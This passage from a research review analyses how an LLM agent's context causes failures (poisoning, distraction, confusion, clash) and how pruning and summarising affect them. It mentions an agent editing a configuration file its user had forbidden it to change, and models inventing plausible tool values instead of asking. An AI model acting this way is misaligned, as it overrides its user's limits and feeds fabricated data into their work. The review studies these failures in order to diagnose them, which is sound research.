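|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Correct the false note, keeping its length | The agent was relying on the falsehood | Clash, if other text contradicted the note |
| Distraction | Replace the record of past actions with neutral text of equal length | The past actions were holding the agent back | Poisoning, if the record contained false statements |
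| Confusion | Replace the minutes with filler of equal length | The content of the minutes was doing harm | Clash, if the minutes contradicted other text |
| Clash | Replace the old copy of the file with filler of equal length | The disagreement between the copies was doing harm | Poisoning or confusion, because the old copy is also wrong and unneeded |

Correcting the note also gives the agent the answer it needs, so a second version should replace the note with a neutral sentence, such as "the server's date format is unknown". If the agent does better with the true sentence but not with the neutral one, it lacked information and the false note was doing little harm.

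Separating poisoning from clash takes three more conditions, in which the researcher gives the agent only the true statement about the date format, only the false one, or both. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time with the true statement and 20% with the false one. If it picks one of the two whenever it sees both, its success rate will lie between those figures. A rate of 50% with both statements would therefore not be evidence that the disagreement itself does harm, but a rate of 10% would be, because the agent would be doing worse than with the false statement alone.

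When a statement is both false and irrelevant, a failure could also be due to either poisoning or confusion. A researcher can test this by replacing the statement with a true one that is equally irrelevant. If the agent recovers, the falsehood was probably to blame. If the agent still fails but does better when filler replaces the statement, the irrelevant subject matter is the likelier cause.

The distraction test is the least precise because replacing the history removes repeated actions, false statements and useful information together. The agent may succeed less often if it needed something in the history. A more precise version would keep the true information and change only how repetitive the actions are.

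A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret. The false note and the time-zone edits might each be enough to mislead the agent, in which case removing only one would change nothing, while removing both might raise success to 75%. Testing every combination of the four changes takes 16 conditions, or 1,600 restarts at 100 each. Even then, small effects would be hard to detect, because with 100 restarts per condition the difference between success rates of 30% and 40% has a standard error of about 6.7 points.

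### What such an experiment has to hold constant

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on its history should provide evidence of this kind. They name four manipulations: repairing errors in the history, replacing it with text of the same length, inserting an error, and changing the apparent source of a passage. The last has no counterpart in Breunig's scheme. In an experiment they cite, researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, so the damage a false statement does depends partly on its apparent source.

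Pakhomov and Nijkamp also cite a test with an 80-round record of social dilemmas, games where players do well by cooperating but are tempted not to. Replacing real rounds with invented cooperative ones raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%, and raised weaker models' cooperation by less. The content of a history can therefore matter a great deal even when its length stays the same. But the cooperative rounds also give the model a new pattern to follow, so the result doesn't show that the original record was distracting.

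Correcting an agent's context doesn't undo changes the agent has already made outside it. By step 60, the date-parser agent has rewritten the time-zone code on disk, so a test that corrects its note at that point measures the note's effect on an agent whose files are already damaged. To measure the total effect of the mistake, the researcher has to restart from a point before the agent made it.

Saved states can also be incomplete in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random. When they restored each state several times with the same random seed, the copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position of the random number generator, and including it removed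 every difference. None of the differences affected the final grade, and the test didn't involve a language model, so it is unclear how much this would matter for a real agent.

### Taxonomies built from annotated runs

Breunig built his list from examples. Other groups have read the records of many runs and sorted the failures, which lets them count each type and check whether different readers agree.

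AgentErrorTaxonomy, presented in *AgentDebug* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), sorts errors by the part of the agent where they arise: memory, reflection, planning, action or system-level operations. The benchmark built with it contains 200 failed trajectories, 100 from ALFWorld and 50 each from GAIA and WebShop, according to the project's code repository (ulab-uiuc, *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*). MAST (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers multi-agent systems and sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and poor verification.

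| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | Runs | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentErrorTaxonomy | Part of the agent | 200 failed runs | No figure in the repository |
| MAST | Specification, coordination or verification | 150 | Kappa of 0.88 on 15 runs |
| Qi and colleagues | What the error contradicts | 486 failed runs | Kappa of 0.91 on customer-service and other tool-use tasks, 0.67 on coding tasks |

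Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 90% of runs and would agree on 20% by chance, kappa is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. MAST's figure is high, but 15 runs can't contain many examples of each of its 14 types. The figures from Qi and colleagues measure agreement on which step caused the failure, not on the reason for it. Agreement was lower for the coding runs, which averaged about 120 steps compared with 29 for the others. Context failures should be most common in long runs, so labels for them may also be less reliable.

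Programs are much worse at this than people. TrajDebug matched the annotators' choice of step in 24.4% of the coding runs, the best result of the 11 methods tested.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that even perfect agreement about finished transcripts would not establish a cause. MAST's verification failures, for instance, also appear often in successful runs. Collections of only failed runs, like those of Zhu, Liu and colleagues and of Qi and colleagues, can't show whether the same errors also occur in successful ones.

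The choice of benchmark can also distort the counts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful attacks on agents in ActBench, a safety benchmark, had arrived through responses from online services. But the attack came through such responses in 84.6% of the labelled tasks to begin with, so the figure doesn't show that they are especially dangerous. A count of Breunig's categories could mislead in the same way, because a benchmark with hundreds of tools gives an agent more opportunities for confusion than one with five.

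Like Breunig's, other taxonomies of agent errors have overlapping categories. *TRAIL* (2025) has one category for an agent that deviates from its task and another for an agent that does something other than its task. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) observes that these describe the same failure, and gives an example of a response that annotators placed in both. *Beyond the Leaderboard* grouped more than 60 named categories from 27 papers into six clusters, one of which is decline caused by accumulated context. It concedes that another team might have drawn the boundaries differently.

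No study seems to have labeled a set of trajectories with Breunig's four terms, although *What Survives Good Context* applies "context poisoning" to one of its own results. So nobody knows how often the four failures occur in practice, how often they coincide, or whether two readers would assign the same label. Annotators would probably agree more if they recorded separately whether a passage was false, irrelevant or inconsistent, instead of choosing one name for the whole failure. They would also need to label successful runs.

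### Failures that none of the terms describe

Breunig's four categories leave out failures caused by missing information. An agent with an empty context would fail at almost any task, even though that context contains nothing false, irrelevant or contradictory and isn't too long. The same kind of failure occurs on a smaller scale when compaction removes the only test log that pointed to the configuration file.

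Other classifications do cover missing information. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) includes "Insufficient Context", where the model's input lacks something essential. AgentErrorTaxonomy lists over-simplification and failed retrieval among its memory errors, and its repository gives the example of an agent that forgets which locations it has visited. Vishnyakova's five criteria for good context include sufficiency, but none of the four failures she lists with them is a lack of information.

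Missing information can also lead to poisoning. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes a study in which users left out details that a tool required, and the models tended to make up plausible values instead of asking. A made-up value poisons the context if it stays in the agent's history and later steps rely on it. Correcting the value would repair that run, but the agent would probably invent another the next time a detail was missing.

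An agent can also break an instruction that is still in its context. Suppose the user starts by forbidding changes to the configuration file, and the agent edits it at step 150. The instruction is true and relevant, and no other text in the context contradicts it. The edit conflicts with the instruction, but clash refers to a conflict already present in what the model reads, and the context doesn't contain both sides until the harness records the edit.

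This gap could be large. Among the errors that Qi and colleagues' annotators blamed for failures, 52.4% in the tool-use runs and 73.4% in the coding runs contradicted the task's instructions. Most of the others contradicted something earlier in the history, such as a tool's output. These figures don't show why the agents made the errors. Some agents may have ignored an instruction because a long history drew their attention away from it, which would be distraction. Others may have misunderstood it from the start.

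Breunig's terms also leave out the opposite of distraction, where a model relies too little on its context. In the TRAIL example with two labels, the agent had planned to use a search tool but instead answered from what it had learned in training and made up part of the output.

The scheme also leaves out position. An agent could overlook the right configuration file because it lay in the middle of a long history, much as the models in Laban and colleagues' summary task neglected documents from the middle of the conversation. A researcher could test this by moving the file to the end of the context and running the agent again. The context would be the same length and its text just as true, relevant and consistent, so any improvement would have to come from the new position.

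## What removing or rewriting context shows about the causes

If an agent does better after its harness deletes old text, that text was probably doing some harm. The kind of harm is much harder to identify, because deleting text usually makes a context shorter, more relevant and more accurate at once. Remedies can also cause failures. In two reports from 2026, agents that had lost part of their history repeated earlier steps, a symptom that developers often blame on too much history.

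### Breunig's six remedies

Breunig proposes six remedies for the four failures, but he names the failure a remedy treats in only two cases. The other pairings in the table are inferred from his descriptions.

| Remedy | What it does | Failure it would treat | Basis for the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Adds only information relevant to the task | Confusion | Inferred |
| Tool selection | Includes only relevant tool definitions | Confusion | Stated by Breunig |
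| Separate contexts | Splits a task among models that each have their own context | Distraction and confusion | Inferred |
| Pruning | Deletes unneeded text | Confusion | Inferred |
| Summarising | Replaces the history with a short summary | Distraction | Stated by Breunig |
| Storing notes outside | Keeps notes where the model can look them up | Distraction and confusion | Inferred |

He doesn't present any of the six as a treatment for poisoning or clash. His example of pruning is a program called Provence, which keeps whatever is relevant to a question. Given a question about ways of leaving the city of Alameda, it cut 95% of a Wikipedia article. A program like this would probably keep a false note about the server's date format in the date-parser agent's context, because the note is highly relevant.

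Suppose a developer prunes that agent's context from 60,000 tokens to 15,000, and its success rate rises from 30% to 55%. The deleted text included the minutes of the parking meeting, the old copy of the parser file, dozens of similar edits and the false note. Deleting it could have helped by reducing any of the four problems, or just by shortening the context. The developer has good reason to keep pruning, but can't tell from this result which of these caused the improvement.

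The evidence Breunig cites for separate contexts has the same weakness, because dividing the work may have helped more than keeping each context clean. In Anthropic's internal test, a team of agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on research tasks. One task was to list the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

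He cites Anthropic's "think" tool as an example of storing notes outside the context. The tool improved results on one benchmark by up to 54%, but that figure comes from combining it with a prompt written for the task, so the prompt may account for some of the gain. Anthropic also describes the tool as giving the model an additional thinking step, and the extra reasoning could have helped even if the notes did nothing to keep the context clear.

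### Tasks that need their earlier steps

Sinha and colleagues tested two remedies for self-conditioning. In the first test, Gemma3 12B kept a running total but saw only the most recent turns. It performed better as the number of visible turns fell.

They attribute the gain to the model seeing fewer of its past mistakes. But a smaller window also shortens the context, and their experiment with fully correct histories showed that accuracy falls as the context grows. The gain could come from either change. The window also can't repair a total that is already wrong, because it keeps that total in the context and removes the words the model would need to recount.

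In the second test, the researchers told models to check their previous total at every turn and, if necessary, add up the whole history again. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better in the early turns, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models had shown no self-conditioning, so the check had little to correct. They barely improved, and they often made mistakes during the check itself.

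The sliding window worked because keeping a running total is what Sinha and colleagues call a Markovian task. Each new total depends only on the latest total and the next number, so everything earlier can safely be dropped. Mittal found the opposite effect, a steeper decline when models were given only a carried-over state and recent history. He suggests that pruning removed information the agent had generated itself and still needed.

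His task with several account balances shows how this could happen. Suppose there are eight accounts, each instruction changes one at random, and the model's reply gives only that account's new balance. If the harness keeps the last five turns, the chance that they don't include a given account is (7/8)⁵, or 51%. With 20 turns, the chance falls to 7%. In the running-sum task, by contrast, the latest reply always contains the whole state.

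This probably explains why the two studies disagree, but only if the carried-over state in Mittal's experiment was incomplete or wrong. A complete and correct list of balances would have made the earlier steps unnecessary there too.

An experiment could test the explanation with the same accounts and instructions in four conditions. Every reply would list either all eight balances or only the one that had just changed, and the model would see either the full history or only the last five turns. If the explanation is right, the short history should do harm only when replies list a single balance. Repeating the short-history conditions with neutral filler in place of the deleted turns would show whether any benefit came from hiding old mistakes or from reducing length.

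### When the lost information is still available

An agent with tools can sometimes recover what its harness has deleted. Min, Wu and colleagues studied this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, a preliminary paper from August 2026. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated applications through code. The applications keep their data, so an agent that loses a result can usually request it again.

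The researchers ran MiniMax-M3 twice on each of 168 tasks. With the full history, it succeeded in 85.7% of runs. They then limited the context to 4,096 tokens and tried seven ways of shortening it, with success rates from 62.2% to 77.1%. These are some of the results:

| History the agent received | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 95.6% | 87.5% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
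| Recent history only | 92.1% | 69.8% | 33.3% | 63.7% |
| Summary, using the prompt from the agent program OpenClaw | 87.7% | 66.7% | 60.3% | 71.4% |
| Summary, using the researchers' improved prompt | 94.7% | 74.0% | 63.5% | 77.1% |

Being able to fetch the data again therefore didn't make up for losing the history. An agent may not know that something is missing, or which command would bring it back. The history also records what the agent has already changed, which may not be obvious from looking at the applications.

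For each of 590 points where the harness had summarised the history, Min and colleagues restored the applications to the same state. They then let the agent continue for up to five actions, either from the new summary or from the text it had replaced. On the first action, the agent working from the summary caused about 11 more errors per 100 continuations. It also repeated an earlier command about 3 more times per 100, and this difference grew on the second action. Both versions started from the same state, so the agent's earlier actions can't explain these differences.

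Another test measured how reliably the agent recognised that it had finished. The researchers went back to the point where a run had ended and sampled the agent's next action ten times. With the smallest context limit, about 2,000 tokens, the agent stopped in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when it had only recent history cut to the same limit. Length can't explain the difference between the summary and the recent history, so the summary itself seems to have made it harder for the agent to recognise that its work was done.

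The third test measured how much a summary changes the agent's choices in general. The researchers compared the probabilities of the agent's possible next actions with those it had under the full history, using a measure that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For example, if the full history leads to one action 70% of the time and another 30%, and a summary makes them equally likely, the difference is 0.2. Three versions of the history gave these results:

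| Treatment of the newest part of the history | Difference from full history |
|---|---|
| Kept word for word after the previous summary | 0.149 |
| Merged into a new summary | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

The new summary kept some of the influence of recent events, but its effect was closer to omitting them than to keeping them word for word. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the possible reasons. The summary may have omitted facts, misreported the agent's progress, or contained the right facts in a form the agent didn't use well.

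Summarizing context to reduce distraction can also introduce new errors. In one case the researchers describe, a summary gave the wrong name for a variable and the agent's code then failed. When they asked a model to improve the summary instructions, it often responded to cases like this by adding a rule that variables don't survive between sessions. That rule would have created a clash, because the agent's own instructions stated that variables do survive.

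The wording of the summary instructions also made a large difference. Another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, succeeded in 82.7% of runs with its full history but in 46.1% with OpenClaw's summary prompt. The researchers' improved prompt raised the success rate to 84.5%. That was 6 more successes in 336 runs than with the full history, too few to show an advantage, but a good summary evidently did little harm here. A poor result with one prompt is therefore weak evidence about summaries in general.

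The 4,096-token limit is also much tighter than most agents face. The histories in these tasks may have been short enough for the models to handle well, in which case shortening them could only do harm. The results don't rule out a benefit for agents with histories of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Repetition caused by missing history

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that researchers at Tencent and several universities trained to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal. In one training campaign, the requested summary length didn't match the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history.

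Agents began repeating work they had already completed. The average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs reached their time limits. Training still produced runs and rewards, so the fault could have gone unnoticed.

This evidence is observational, because the campaign had no parallel group with working summaries and training was changing the model at the same time. Longer runs also aren't always a bad sign. In the project's main training run, the average number of turns rose from 10.4 to about 20.7 while rewards and benchmark scores improved. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend checking what an agent remembers before penalising it for long runs, since a penalty wouldn't fix the memory loss.

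In the controlled test described earlier, Qwen3 8B repeated its latest tool call far more often when the history no longer contained that call, which makes this explanation more plausible.

Distraction and lost history can produce the same behaviour but need opposite fixes. If the date-parser agent makes the same edit for a third time, the developer should first check whether the context still contains the earlier edits and their test results. If they are missing, the agent may not know that it has tried the edit before, and shortening the history would probably make things worse. If they are present, distraction is a more likely cause, though a false diagnosis could also be responsible.

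The same doubt applies to the Pokémon agent, whose harness regularly summarised its history. Restoring a missing record and checking whether the repetition stopped would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

### Deleting old turns or summarising them

Shortening the history worked much better in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Three models searched for answers to 150 difficult questions from each of three benchmarks. In three of the conditions, the harness shortened the history whenever it filled 30% of the context window. In the fourth, called SelfCompact, the model regularly checked its progress against a short set of criteria and summarised only when these were met, for instance when it had settled part of the question.

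| Treatment of the history | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 36.6% | 54.6% | 48.9% |
| Delete everything | 38.2% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| Keep the last three turns | 41.2% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Summarise at 30% | 41.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Summarise when the criteria are met | 46.4% | 63.9% | 59.2% |

Even deleting the whole history worked better than keeping it, but perhaps only because deletion gave the agent room for more searches. An agent that kept everything had to stop when its context window was full, while the others could continue. A fairer test of whether old text does harm would stop every agent after the same number of searches, before any of them ran out of space.

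Comparing summarising with keeping the last three turns is more informative, because both methods shortened the history at the same point and let the agent continue. Their scores differed by less than a point for every model, so on these tasks a summary of the older turns was hardly more useful than the latest turns alone. Losing history did more damage in AppWorld, possibly in part because an agent that forgets an action there may attempt it again, whereas a search agent can repeat a lookup without changing anything.

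Choosing a better moment to summarise added 4.5 to 4.9 points. In one example, the agent had to establish four facts to reach the answer "Medusa mushroom". When it summarised at a fixed interval, it lost facts it had already verified and guessed "Morel Mushroom". When it summarised after verifying each fact, it kept all four and answered correctly. However, SelfCompact also tended to summarise earlier, so some of its advantage could come from shorter contexts.

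The same researchers tracked how answers to competition maths problems changed over 12 summaries made at fixed intervals. The small model they examined went from a wrong answer to a right one 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, so 40.4% of these changes were for the worse. There was no comparison group that continued from the full history, so it is unclear how many answers would have changed without the summaries. The net gain is also hard to attribute to cleaner contexts, because the model used an average of 44,000 tokens per problem with summaries and 16,000 without them.

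### Whether to keep failed actions in view

Developers also disagree about whether to remove an agent's mistakes. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, July 2025) advises keeping them, based on experience at Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent. Ji argues that seeing a failed action and the resulting error message makes a model less likely to try something similar, but he gives no measurements.

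In the self-conditioning experiments, by contrast, models made fewer new errors when their history contained fewer old ones. Ji reports a related problem in the same post. When the Manus agent reviewed a batch of 20 CVs, it often fell into repeating similar actions because its context was full of them. He recommends slightly varying the wording and format of past actions. A series of failed actions could create the same kind of pattern, so his advice to keep failures in context can conflict with his advice to avoid repetition.

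Part of the disagreement comes from considering different kinds of error. Ji is referring to actions that visibly failed, such as a command followed by an error message. In the running-sum experiment, nothing in the history distinguished the false totals from correct ones. An agent can learn from an error marked as a failure, but without that mark it may treat the error as correct and build on it.

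Marking the error may not be enough, though. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20%. The models' new attempts tended to contain errors similar in structure to the earlier ones. Neither external feedback nor the models' own successful checks of the earlier attempts eliminated the effect. Cleaning the context helped but didn't fully restore performance.

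These results are evidence against keeping failed attempts at a reasoning problem in context, but they don't show whether agents should keep theirs. A reasoning problem usually contains all the information needed to solve it, so a failed attempt adds little. When an agent's command fails, the error message may contain information the agent couldn't have gotten otherwise, such as a missing file or a required argument.

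Gumaan's results on tool calls, described earlier, give each side some support. Small models tended to copy a failed call that stayed in the history, but they also repeated themselves more when it was removed. A short note on what failed and why might preserve the warning without giving the model a full example to copy.

The developer also has to recognise a mistake before removing it. An error message automatically identifies a failed command, but there is no similar signal for the date-parser agent's false diagnosis. Once a test shows that the diagnosis is wrong, the harness could delete it or mark it as wrong, and an experiment should compare the two.

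The researcher could restart the agent many times from the same point, each time with the files restored to their original state and one of four versions of the diagnosis in its context.

| Version | Text in the context |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | "The bug is in the time-zone code" |
| Marked | The same sentence, followed by the test result that disproves it |
| Short note | "Changing the time-zone code did not fix the bug" |
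| Deleted | Neutral filler |

Filler would keep all four contexts at the same length. If Ji is right, the agent should do better with the marked version than with the deleted one, but it should do worse if agents behave like the models Cheng and colleagues tested. The researcher would need to record both how often the agent returns to the time-zone code and how often it fixes the bug, because an agent could avoid the old mistake and still make a similar one elsewhere.
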